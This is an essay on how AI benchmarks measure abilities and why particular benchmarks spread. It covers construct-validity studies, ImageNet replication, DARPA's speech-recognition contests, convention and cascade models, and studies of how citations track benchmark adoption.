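Capability benchmarks passed the first half of this test, since those with the same label generally ranked the models alike. But rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other, so the second half failed. Only summarisation benchmarks ranked the models differently from benchmarks for other capabilities.

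In a second analysis, Desai and colleagues tested whether they could predict a model's answers to individual questions on two benchmarks better with a separate ability level for each benchmark than with one level for both. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate levels improved the predictions by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore helped no more than separating one reasoning test from another.

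Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same property often disagreed. Correlations among bias benchmarks, among benchmarks for detecting unsafe content, and among benchmarks for refusing harmful requests varied widely, and many were near or below zero. A company's model could look biased or unbiased depending on which benchmark the company ran.

Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a score format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a label, such as "reasoning". The effect of the label disappeared when score formats were grouped only by whether a language model was the judge.

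In their results, the clearest individual failure is BBQ-accuracy, a score from a benchmark on social stereotypes. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The correct option is "not answerable". A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. On average, BBQ-accuracy's correlations were 0.15 stronger with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A rising score may therefore reflect better reasoning, whether or not the model has become less biased.

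Models that did well on benchmarks for refusal tended to do badly on benchmarks for over-refusal, meaning refusing harmless requests. Desai and colleagues treat this as evidence that the two kinds of benchmark measure different things. Both could also measure a single disposition, caution, which raises scores on one and lowers them on the other.

The level of agreement between benchmarks is uncertain evidence of what they measure. Two distinct abilities can rise together, as height and shoe size do in children. Larger models with better training may improve at both knowledge and reasoning, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of this general improvement. Their result shows that rankings don't distinguish the two labels, but not that the models have only one ability. Weak agreement between safety benchmarks is also ambiguous, since "bias" may cover several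 separate things that no single test should capture.

Agreement can also be weak when researchers compare individual items instead of whole benchmarks. *BenchBrowser* (2026) retrieved benchmark items relevant to a particular use and compared the model ranking on those items with the ranking on the original items. The two rankings often agreed poorly, and sometimes hardly at all. Rankings from same-sized samples of the original items agreed much better with each other, so the small number of items does not explain the weak agreement.

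### Making validity a hypothesis that can fail

Readers of the correlation studies have to judge how much lower a correlation must be before two constructs count as separate. Coston replaces this judgement with a hypothesis test. The test starts from the assumption that an algorithm predicts a forbidden outcome at least as well as the intended ones, and a developer who claims validity has to reject this assumption with a limited risk of error.

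In the admissions example, the model used law school applicants' test scores and earlier grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. Coston adjusted the model's predictions separately for each outcome, then ranked the errors for each applicant. For 91% of applicants, the adjusted predictions were more accurate for race than for first-year grades, overall grades or passing the bar exam. For 45.7%, they were least accurate for gender. A second model, trained to hide race, did not pass the test for race either.

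The 91% is less striking than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data were white. A model that knew nothing about the applicants and gave each a 93% chance of being white would have a smaller average error on race than on grades split at the median. However, a measure that does not depend on this imbalance also gives cause for concern. The model scored a randomly chosen white applicant above a randomly chosen non-white one 89% of the time, but scored an applicant with above-median first-year grades above one with lower grades only 63% of the time.

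Coston's procedure is for algorithms that predict yes-or-no outcomes, but a benchmark creator could adapt the design. Suppose the company says that Graduate Science Reasoning measures reasoning rather than recall. It could name two outcomes in advance, such as success in solving unfamiliar problems and success in recalling textbook facts, and claim that benchmark scores predict the first better than the second. If data from a range of models did not support this claim, the company would not have justified the name "reasoning". The result would not prove that the benchmark measures recall, since a test with a few dozen models can easily miss a real difference.

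### The evaluation trap

All these methods assume that people know what they mean by an ability before they test for it. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that benchmarks gradually change what they mean. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. A benchmark has to specify what counts as evidence of an ability, so it contains a theory of what that ability is.
2. Researchers treat success on the benchmark as evidence of the wider ability.
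3. They select and improve systems by their scores, so the systems come to fit the benchmark's theory.
4. Scores become the main sign of progress, and researchers begin to understand the ability as whatever the benchmark detects.
5. From then on, the scores cannot reveal what the systems still lack.
6. The field may therefore go on making progress by its own standards while the original ability stays out of reach and nobody notices.

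The fourth step distinguishes Kalaitzidis's loop from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Goodhart's law would apply if teachers taught only the material on a history exam, and their pupils got high marks but knew little history. The loop would be complete when the teachers themselves came to use "history" to mean that material.

His example is a proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn autonomously from the world. They suggest measuring how many trials a system needs to learn a new task, compared with people, and how many hours of exposure it needs to acquire language as a child does. Kalaitzidis objects that both tests measure the result of learning and not how it happened. One of the traditions the proposal draws on treats learning as constant correction through feedback from the environment.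 He suggests that evaluators test for this by interrupting the feedback and seeing whether learning suffers.

The first three premises are plausible. Every scoring rule leaves something out, and Bean and colleagues' figures suggest that many benchmark creators never justify inferring an ability from a score. The objection to the worked case also depends on the assumption that an ability requires a particular mechanism, which is reasonable for some claims. But a customer who wants correct translations may not care how the system produces them, as long as it keeps producing them in new situations.

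The argument depends on its fourth premise, but Kalaitzidis offers no measurements for it. The premise is a historical claim, and researchers could check it by collecting definitions of "reasoning" from papers published before and after a reasoning benchmark became widely used. Judges who don't know the dates could then rate how closely each definition matches the benchmark. If later definitions did not match more closely, that would count against the premise.

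Some evidence already counts against the idea that nobody notices. Eriksson and colleagues collected about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject is the weaknesses of benchmarks, and almost 55% of them appeared in 2023 or later. But they left out papers that only propose new benchmarks, partly because many of those question few of the assumptions behind benchmarking. Someone who defends the idea of the trap could reply that the critics stand outside the dominant way of thinking, but the claim becomes unfalsifiable if every critic counts as an outsider.

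Kalaitzidis proposes a method for auditing benchmarks that derives test criteria from a theory of the ability. He says that people should reject the method if ordinary benchmarks predict relevant behaviour in genuinely new conditions at least as well as his criteria do. This is testable, although someone would have to decide beforehand which conditions count as new. But the result wouldn't settle whether the trap exists, because his criteria could predict badly if he had chosen the wrong remedy for a real problem, and they could predict well even if researchers had never changed their idea of any ability. He also says that independent auditors should reach comparable results, but that disagreement between them would be "a finding rather than a defect", which makes it hard to see what would count as a failure of agreement.

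### Rankings on new test sets

In a simpler version of the trap, years of work on a benchmark improve models only at that benchmark. If that had happened, the gains should shrink or vanish on a new test of the same ability. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by rebuilding the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a benchmark of much smaller images. For ImageNet, they took new photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave annotators the original instructions and ended up with 10,000 images.

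They split the difference between a model's old and new error rates into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

Here L_S and L_S′ are the error rates on the old and new test sets, and L_D and L_D′ are the error rates on the populations of images from which those sets were drawn. The first bracket is the effect of fitting models to the old test images, the second is the difference between the two populations, and the third is chance in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one percentage point either way, far less than the observed drops in accuracy of 11 to 14 points.

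The first two parts are harder to separate for a single model, so Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Newer models lost less accuracy on the new images, even though they had benefited from more years of tuning on the old ones. Accuracy on the new ImageNet images was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. By this formula, a model at 70% on the old images would get about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model at 80% would get about 68.6%, a gain of about 11 points. For CIFAR-10 the multiplier was 1.69.

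The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images, since they could recover almost the original scores by keeping only the easiest candidates. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later found that the replication's way of measuring image quality had introduced a bias. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained. The drop is therefore weaker evidence that models cope badly with new images than it first appeared.

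Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a later study that changed the data more. Salaudeen and the machine learning researcher Moritz Hardt took six well-known algorithms that had raised ImageNet scores and trained them on a different image collection, called ImageNot. The algorithms made similar gains on it. Salaudeen and Hardt argue that stable rankings are enough to justify using a benchmark like ImageNet to track engineering progress.

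This evidence refutes the simple version of the trap for ImageNet, since the gains carried over to images that nobody had tuned for. It is weaker evidence against Kalaitzidis's own version, because Recht and colleagues deliberately kept the original definition of the task, in which a model sees a photograph and labels it. Their test therefore could not reveal anything that this definition leaves out. A better check would be to define the ability differently and see whether the models still rank in the same order.

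The results are less reassuring where researchers have moved further from the original task. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected better labels for the same images. Accuracy on the old labels closely tracked accuracy on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but less closely among the stronger models. *LOVM* (2023) compared ways of predicting which of several image-text models would do best on a given dataset. The models' actual ranking changed from one dataset to another, which a single ranking based on ImageNet could not reflect.

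Stable rankings support the claim that one model classifies ordinary photographs better than another, if the gap between their scores is large enough. They also support choosing a method that did well on ImageNet for a similar task. They give much less support to the claim that a model is the best in the world. In Recht and colleagues' results, the model ranked first on the old images came third on the new ones, and the model ranked fourth came first. Both scored 72.2% on the new images, so their order there was not meaningful.

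All of the models could lose 11 points and keep their places, so a stable ranking cannot show that a model is accurate enough for medical use or has reached human level. It also cannot identify the ability behind the scores. If every model recognised cows partly by the grass around them, and the better models did this more skilfully, their order would stay the same on any number of new test sets full of cows in fields.

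Desai and colleagues found that reasoning benchmarks agree with knowledge benchmarks on how language models rank about as closely as they agree with each other. When a new set of reasoning questions ranks the models in the same order as an old set, researchers can take this as a successful replication. But a company that cites the agreement as proof that its model reasons would also have to explain why a test of knowledge gives almost the same order.

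## Four explanations of why a benchmark spreads

Most of the evidence that ImageNet rankings carry over to other images dates from 2019 or later, when researchers had been competing on the benchmark for nearly a decade. Its early users must have had some other reason for choosing it. Saying that such a benchmark became "the standard" or "the fashion", as commentators often do, rules nothing out, because people can stretch either word to cover a benchmark's rise, its survival and its decline.

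Suppose a university group reports its results on Graduate Science Reasoning, the hypothetical benchmark of 200 questions. There are four possible explanations for why the group chose this benchmark, and they differ in what would make the group stop using it.

- Testing: the group uses the benchmark because it exposes claims to failure. The group would stop if it learned that weak systems score as well as strong ones.
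- Convention: the group needs to compare its system with others, and the others have scores on this benchmark. It would stop if most of its rivals moved to another.
- Imitation: the group uses the benchmark because prominent researchers do, without independent evidence that it is good. It would stop if those researchers dropped it.
- Promotion: the group's own system does well on the benchmark. It would stop if the system began to look bad there.

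### Pierce's letter and DARPA's contests

The best historical evidence for testing comes from speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, attacked the field in a letter to an acoustics journal. He compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour". His more useful complaint was that the work had been "an experience, not an experiment", because the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite from it.

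The linguist Mark Liberman tells this story in *Fred Jelinek*, his 2010 obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech recognition research. Pierce had already chaired a committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation, and Liberman thinks the letter did even more damage. Most American companies and universities left the field or retreated to narrow problems, such as recognising single words from a small vocabulary. Furui recalls in *Whither Speech Recognition?* (2015) that Bell Laboratories stopped its speech recognition research for several years, until a visiting researcher from the Japanese company NTT restarted it.

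DARPA, the US defence research agency, had its own reasons to want a measure of progress. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based on archives and 45 interviews, describes how the agency gave leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results, so at meetings they watched how confident the speaker seemed and how the other grantees reacted.

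In the late 1980s DARPA tried what Liberman calls the common task method. The agency chose a task and a way to score it automatically, such as by the share of words a system transcribed correctly. All the teams received the same training data, then ran their systems on recordings they had not seen. The winner would get the grant, but every team had to share its methods. Koch and Peterson credit a programme manager, Allen Sears, with the idea in 1985. Liberman credits his colleague Charles Wayne with adopting it for a new programme in 1986, and traces it partly to Jelinek's group at IBM, which was already comparing algorithms on fixed data.

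Wayne organised the first contest in 1987. A team from Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that finds the most probable words for a recording. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". According to Koch and Peterson, the statistical system won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical system beat the hand-written rules decisively.

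Those contests fit the testing explanation well. The advocates of rules had a system competing, could not see the test recordings, and lost on a measure they had known in advance. Two contests could not refute every possible rule-based system, and the share of correct words is a crude measure because it ignores how much each word matters to the sentence. But anyone who still thought rules were better now had to explain the result, and the best answer was to build a rule-based system that won.

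Liberman gives several reasons why the method lasted. A newcomer could start work at once, because the task and the data were ready. Competing teams came to share goals and assumptions. Above all, the scores showed gradual progress, so DARPA could justify steady funding for decades before anyone had a highly successful product. Many small improvements accumulated, and by 2010 speech recognition and machine translation were usable in many applications without any major breakthrough. In his 2017 account, the statistician David Donoho emphasises the referee. Competitors submit their prediction rules to the referee, which runs them on data the competitors can't see and reports the results automatically.

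DARPA's method may also have spread for reasons other than its merits. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that DARPA had the authority and the money to make its method the norm, and a team may enter a contest because it needs the grant, whatever it thinks of the test. Liberman himself suspects that DARPA's main motive at first was to persuade sceptics that the new programme would avoid glamour and deceit. If he is right, the testing also served as promotion, because a contest reassures sceptics only if the entrants could have done badly.

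Researchers kept using the method when no funder required it, which is better evidence that they found it useful. It may have helped them catch bad ideas, compare their systems with other people's, or both. Liberman and Koch and Peterson are not independent sources on this, because Liberman had worked at Bell Laboratories and gave Koch and Peterson a detailed history of the field.

DARPA's contests also help explain why researchers took up benchmarks in general, but not why one benchmark spreads and another with equally well-hidden test data does not.

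### The "iron rule"

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, Moritz Hardt calls the need to beat the best previous score the "iron rule" of machine learning. Koch and Peterson say that record scores gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a requirement for publication at the leading conferences, although a record alone was not enough.

This rule can overturn expert opinion. In 2012, when neural networks were out of favour, one called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with an error rate more than 10 percentage points below that of any competitor. Its design was close to that of a network from 1989, but training on graphics chips allowed it to have 60 million adjustable values instead of about 10,000. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), a collection of researchers' views, Andrew Gordon Wilson says that it took striking results on a benchmark the community broadly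 understood to start changing minds. His remark supports testing as an explanation, since an unpopular method won, but it also suggests that convention played a part, because the result persuaded people who already knew the benchmark.

The iron rule is a weaker test than DARPA's contests. A contest entrant gets a score even if it is bad, while a researcher whose method doesn't beat the record can choose not to write a paper. The test data are often less secure too. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how a graduate student, David Aha, made a collection of datasets available for anyone to download. Researchers who use such datasets have all the data, so they can only promise not to train on the part set aside for testing.

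Hardt makes a related point in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Statisticians recommended locking test sets in a vault, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because researchers broke the rules that should have made benchmarks reliable, and the rankings still proved reliable, which they learned only in hindsight. If researchers had used benchmarks only to expose false claims, they should have fought to keep the test data hidden. Many gave up hidden test data but kept the shared score, which suggests that comparison mattered a great deal to them.

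### What benchmarking left out

Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarks settled disputes that years of argument had not. They object that the field came to treat benchmarks as the only way to tell whether a contribution was good. Scientists usually judge work on several grounds, including accuracy, simplicity, cost and how much it explains, but a benchmark measures only accuracy.

A change in how researchers presented results illustrates this. Early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, a graph of a method's accuracy against the number of training examples. On such a graph, a method that reached 85% with 1,000 examples could look more impressive than one that reached 87% with a million. Benchmark tables, which show only the final accuracy, largely replaced learning curves. In a table, the method with 87% ranks higher, and a researcher whose method learns from few examples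 can't show that advantage.

According to Koch and Peterson, this also made researchers cautious. If a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is to slightly improve the method that holds the record. They searched 90,000 papers published in 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for keywords connected with five approaches to AI. From 2013 the publication rate for neural networks rose sharply, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the growing field fell. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, like a farm that grows a single, very productive crop.

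Benchmarking alone cannot have caused this. In Koch and Peterson's own history, researchers competed on benchmarks for about 25 years before 2012, while several families of methods flourished side by side. The two therefore give much of the credit to graphics chips, huge datasets and the money of large technology companies. Their later paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a loop. Researchers favored large neural networks because the networks scored well on benchmarks that measured accuracy. They then relied on benchmarks because the networks were so hard to understand that there were few other ways to judge them.

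A defender of benchmarks could say that researchers moved to neural networks because the networks worked better, which would produce the same publication counts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of these networks, made this argument in 2017 after two prizewinning researchers compared the field to alchemy. He replied that sticking to methods with a good theory while ignoring ones that work better is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere. One could decide between the two accounts by studying sciences that gained the same chips and large datasets but rarely used benchmarks. If those sciences narrowed just as much, benchmarking would probably not be the cause. Koch and Peterson do not make this comparison, and they think it is impossible to answer whether a monoculture is better or worse than ordinary basic science.

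Their argument matters for the testing explanation even if benchmarks caused only part of the narrowing. A benchmark may be a severe test of the claim that one method is more accurate than another, but leave untested the claim that a method explains its answers or learns from little data. A field that rewards only accuracy has little reason to build tests of those other claims.

### A worse test that nobody leaves

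The word "benchmark" comes from surveying. Eriksson and colleagues explain that surveyors used a horizontal groove in a surface, called a bench mark, as a reference point for measuring heights. A groove half a metre higher would have worked as well, as long as everyone measured from the same one. AI benchmarks are partly arbitrary in the same way, because a researcher can learn little from a score of 86% without other systems' scores on the same test.

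A small example shows how the need for comparison can keep a bad test in use. Suppose that test A has a quality of 3 and test B a quality of 5, in arbitrary units. A user of either test also gains 4 times the share of all users who are on it, because more users mean more scores to compare. If s is the share on A, the benefits are:

A: 3 + 4s

B: 5 + 4(1 − s)

With 90% of users on A, a user who stays gets 3 + 3.6 = 6.6, while one who switches to B alone gets 5 + 0.4 = 5.4. Users therefore stay on A, even if they know that B is the better test. Each would get 9 if everyone used B, but only 7 if everyone used A.

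The two benefits are equal when s is 75%, so A stays in use as long as its share is above that. Suppose a fifth of all users move from A to B together. A's share falls to 70%, and the movers get 6.2, a little less than before. Those who stayed get only 5.8, so they have a reason to follow, and eventually everybody gains. A funder can start such a move by paying people to accept the temporary loss, which is one way to understand DARPA's influence.

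By the same arithmetic, users may stay with test A even after someone finds faults in it. If the faults reduce its quality from 3 to 2, staying still yields 5.6 and switching yields 5.4. A's quality has to fall below 1.8 before anyone would switch on their own. But a convention keeps a worse test in use only when comparison is valuable enough. If A's quality were still 3 but users gained 2 times the share instead of 4, staying would yield 4.8 and switching 5.2, and A would lose its users one by one.

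Shared tools further strengthen a convention. Hardt's essay describes how the software developed around ImageNet made it increasingly easy to build models on that benchmark. A new rival would have lacked that software, however good its photographs were.

### How sensible people copy a mistake

The example began with 90% of users on test A. One possible explanation for that share is an information cascade, which occurs when people reasonably treat other people's choices as evidence. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described this process in 1992.

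Suppose two new benchmarks appear at the same time and one is better. Researchers choose between them one after another. Each takes a quick look and forms a private opinion that has a 70% chance of being right. Each can see what earlier researchers chose, but not what they thought. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

1. The first researcher follows her own opinion.
2. The second makes the same choice if he agrees with it. If he disagrees, his opinion and her choice cancel out, and he tosses a coin.
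3. If both chose A, the third chooses A even if she privately prefers B. Her opinion cancels the first researcher's, and the second researcher's choice still tips the balance towards A.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have chosen A in any case, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and he also chooses A. So does everyone after him.
5. If the first two chose differently, their choices cancel out, and the process starts again with the next two.

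Both members of a pair choose the better benchmark with probability 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.595, where the second term covers disagreements in which the coin toss selects the better benchmark. Both choose the worse one with probability 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195. In the remaining 21% of cases, they choose different benchmarks. About 25% of the cascades that form, 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), therefore settle on the worse benchmark, even though nobody has reasoned incorrectly.

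A researcher who ignored everyone else would be wrong 30% of the time, so a crowd of thousands does barely better than one person. If 11 researchers had published their private opinions and followed the majority, they would have been wrong about 8% of the time.

A cascade starts sooner when the first researcher to choose is prominent. Suppose she is famous and the others believe her judgement is right 85% of the time. The second researcher then follows her even when his own opinion differs, so the cascade begins after one choice. If she is really right only 70% of the time, like everyone else, the crowd will be wrong 30% of the time.

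However, cascades are fragile. Once two researchers have chosen A, everyone can work out that A has about a 75% chance of being the better benchmark, and this figure stays at 75% when a thousand more people join. If somebody then publishes a check that favours B, even one no more reliable than a single private opinion, the next researcher will again choose according to their own opinion. By contrast, the convention in the previous example could survive the news that A was the worse test, since its users already knew that. Whether people keep using a benchmark after someone reports a serious defect is therefore good evidence of why they were using it.

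The calculation shows that imitation could spread a bad benchmark, not that it has done so. Some related evidence comes from Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, who told Koch and Peterson that machine learning used to be prone to fashions in methods. Decision trees gave way to support vector machines, which gave way to a family of Bayesian models. The methods had similar accuracy, so benchmark scores did not settle the choice between them, and hype could influence it. Theoretical appeal mattered too, and Koch and Peterson's publication counts, which also rise and fall, cannot separate its effect from that of hype. Still, a researcher choosing between benchmarks has even less evidence to go by, because no agreed score ranks benchmarks.

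### Choosing the test that flatters

Promotion can spread a benchmark even when nobody is uncertain about a model's quality, because a company only has to know which scores make its model look good. Hardt notes that chief executives now cite their company's score on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, in presentations to shareholders. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026), a study of the benchmarks that companies highlight, argues that these benchmarks work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" that support a company's market position.

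Promotion explains one company's choice of benchmark more easily than it explains how a benchmark spreads. If three companies each lead on a different benchmark and each announces only its own lead, no benchmark has more than one user. Promotion can still produce a common benchmark when systems improve quickly. If one company scores 80% in January, a second 83% in April and a third 85% in July, each can announce a record on the same test, and to an outsider their shared use of it looks just like a convention.

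If a fourth company scores 81% in October and needs the benchmark for comparison, it will report the score, because readers expect it and would notice if it were missing. If the company only wants publicity, it will leave the score out.

### What each explanation predicts

The predictions below assume that one explanation works alone. They concern tendencies across many benchmarks, since almost any single case could be an exception.

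| What to observe | Testing | Convention | Imitation | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of use | Moderate: different claims need different tests | High: a few benchmarks for each task | High, but early choices and luck decide which benchmark wins | Low, unless each new system sets a record on the same benchmark |
| Response to reported defects | Users repair the benchmark or leave it, even if rivals stay | Most users stay until many can move together | Use falls quickly once a credible report is public | Users ignore defects that raise their own scores |
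| Role of the authors' prominence | Small between benchmarks of equal quality | Large at the start, when users guess what others will choose; small later | Large, even between benchmarks of equal quality | Small: the user's own score matters more |
| Publication of losing results | Users publish them, since a failure is informative | Users publish them, since readers expect the score | No clear prediction | Users leave them out |
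| Timing of abandonment | When scores no longer separate good systems from bad | Late, and in a group | Soon after prominent users leave | When the user's system falls behind or can no longer show a gain |

Some observations fit more than one explanation. If a handful of benchmarks account for most use, either convention or imitation could be the cause. If companies drop a saturated benchmark, it may be because it no longer separates the best systems, or because it no longer lets them announce an impressive gain. The explanations are easier to distinguish by how users respond when a benchmark has defects or when their own system loses on it, because they then have to choose between learning something, keeping their results comparable and looking good.

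The four explanations can also apply to the same benchmark, at the same time or one after another. A famous laboratory's choice may start a cascade that takes a benchmark past the 75% mark, after which convention would keep it in use even if every user came to doubt its quality. Researchers may still use it to detect bad methods, and the winners may still advertise their scores. To learn why it spread, researchers have to estimate how much each explanation contributed, using evidence from different stages of its history.

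## How researchers choose benchmarks

Researchers rarely record why they chose one benchmark over another, so most studies of the question count the benchmarks researchers used or cited and infer their reasons. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues made what they call the first such count across all of machine learning, using Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked papers to their tasks and datasets. Their trend figures cover 2015 to 2020, so they describe the field before ChatGPT.

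### Concentration and borrowing before ChatGPT

For each of 133 tasks, such as image generation, Koch and colleagues measured how unevenly researchers spread their use over the available datasets. They used the Gini coefficient, which economists apply to unequal incomes:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of uses of dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the mean number of uses. Because the formula is biased when n is small, they multiplied the result by n/(n − 1). The corrected value is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if researchers use a task's five datasets 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times, G is 0.48 and the corrected value is 0.60, the median across tasks in 2020.

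In their statistical model, the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, with the size and age of each task held constant. The trend was weaker in natural language processing, and its direction there depended on how they specified the model. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), which uses the same catalogue, also reports very uneven use. The top 22% of language datasets with first results in 2018 were used in as many papers as all the rest combined.

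Koch and colleagues also found that, in the median task, researchers used datasets created for other tasks 57.8% of the time. The figure was 71.9% in computer vision and 27.4% in natural language processing. Researchers borrowed this often even though 62.5% of the datasets in use in the median task were created specifically for it. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers used a dataset developed for generating images.

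This borrowing fits poorly with the testing explanation, because a different claim should usually need a different test. Researchers sometimes add new labels to a borrowed dataset, which makes it a different test, but the catalogue doesn't separate those datasets from ones reused unchanged. Convention doesn't explain the first borrowing either, because only later groups had scores on the new task to compare with. The first group to evaluate image generation on a dataset made for recognising objects must have had another reason, such as the dataset's size or familiarity.

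Koch and colleagues were able to trace 43,140 dataset uses to the institutions that introduced the datasets, going by the affiliation of each dataset paper's last author. Twelve institutions accounted for more than half of those uses. This may be because researchers defer to elite institutions, but it may also be because large datasets are expensive to make and some require material that few organisations hold, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars.

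The catalogue was a rough record of use because it linked a dataset to a paper if the dataset's name appeared several times in the text. Koch and colleagues removed links where the dataset and paper had no task in common, but some of the remaining papers may only have discussed the dataset or used it to train a model. The researchers also left out datasets that only their creators had used. Including these would have made use look even more concentrated.

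### Newer counts of attention

More recent figures measure something different. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, started from a registry of 248 benchmarks for language models and gave benchmarks an authority score:

a = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars)

The stars are bookmarks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Cebrian and colleagues divided each benchmark's score among its authors' institutions. They report that three institutions hold nearly half of the total, and the top one holds 31%.

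The paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives a concentration index of 0.042 for institutions, but this index is the sum of the squared shares, and a single institution with a 31% share would by itself contribute 0.31², or 0.096. The Gini coefficient is 0.89 in the main text but 0.675 at the start of a robustness check. The researchers also used a language model to infer where each author worked, which adds another source of error.

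Cebrian and colleagues found no statistically significant change in concentration over time, so their data can't confirm that the earlier trend continued. Their ten highest-scoring benchmarks barely overlap with the core tests in HELM, a well-known suite for evaluating language models. Attention in papers and on GitHub may therefore poorly predict which benchmarks evaluators run.

Convention and imitation would both lead researchers to concentrate on a few benchmarks, so even an exact measure of concentration would be little help in identifying their motives. Cebrian and colleagues built a simulation in which each newcomer favours benchmarks in proportion to their past popularity raised to the power 1.5, with a penalty for overuse. Without the penalty, a benchmark with 90 past uses would be 27 times as likely to attract the newcomer as one with 10. The formula doesn't include quality, yet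 one benchmark came to dominate the simulation when almost no new ones appeared.

### What went with adoption in 31 safety benchmarks

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that popular benchmarks share. They collected every benchmark paper from November 2022 to November 2024 that they could find on three safety problems of language models. They found 12 papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), 13 on hallucination (a model inventing facts) and 6 on prompt injection (an attacker hiding instructions in text that a model will read). As a control group, they took 382 other papers on the same problems from four online reading lists.

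There is no central record of which benchmarks researchers run, so Chu and colleagues measured adoption mainly by citations per day since release, excluding authors' citations of their own work. The benchmark papers did not differ significantly from the control papers in citations per day, but they did have more GitHub stars.

Two doctoral researchers then independently tried to run each benchmark's code for up to four hours, and Chu and colleagues kept the better result. Twelve of the 31 benchmarks (39%), or half of the 24 that came with code, ran without modification. Nine more ran after repairs, and three did not run. The most common faults were mismatched software package versions and references to files that did not exist.

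Benchmark papers tended to be cited more when their best-known author was more prominent. Chu and colleagues measured prominence by the h-index. A researcher with an h-index of 40 has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each. Across 31 papers, the rank correlation between the highest h-index on a paper and the paper's citations per day was 0.71. This figure is imprecise because the sample is small. If the papers were a random sample of similar benchmarks, a rough 95% confidence interval would run from a little under 0.5 to about 0.85.

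Benchmarks with runnable code also had a significantly higher citation rate than those without accessible code (p = 0.004). The difference was also significant for code that ran without modification (p = 0.005), but not for code that needed repairs. Only three benchmarks had code that failed outright, so Chu and colleagues could not conclude whether benchmarks with runnable code are cited more than those with broken code.

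Chu and colleagues found no significant correlation between adoption and any of their measures of code quality. These included scores from Pylint, a program that checks for errors and untidy style, and other measures of complexity and maintenance. However, with 27 code collections, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.4 to count as significant, and more after a correction for the number of tests, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

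### Does this mean that researchers follow fashion?

These results don't clearly show that safety researchers follow famous names and ignore quality. Chu and colleagues warn against reading the correlations as causes, and the argument for that conclusion has several weak points.

A paper may cite a benchmark without running it, for example to criticise it or list it as related work. Citations per day and GitHub stars per day, both measures of adoption, were only moderately correlated (rank correlation 0.47). Famous researchers may also attract more citations for everything they publish. If prominence had the same effect on the 382 control papers, the 0.71 would reflect general citation habits rather than anything specific to how people choose benchmarks.

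A much-cited benchmark adds to its authors' reputations, which could explain some of the correlation between popularity and prominence. But this can't directly explain much of it, because one additional paper can raise a researcher's h-index by at most one point.

A more serious possibility is that prominent researchers write better benchmarks. They may have more experience and find it easier to recruit good collaborators and pay for expert checking. Users who chose these researchers' benchmarks would then be choosing better ones, whether or not they had examined the quality. Chu and colleagues say they can't separate this explanation from the Matthew effect, the tendency of already recognized scientists to receive more recognition.

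Author prominence also had no significant correlation with coding standards, but that doesn't show that prominent authors' benchmarks were no better. Pylint doesn't check whether a set of jailbreak prompts resembles what attackers try, or whether a hallucination benchmark's answer key is correct. A test can be good or worthless however tidy its code is. Researchers who ignore Pylint scores are therefore not ignoring evidence about construct validity, which Chu and colleagues did not measure directly.

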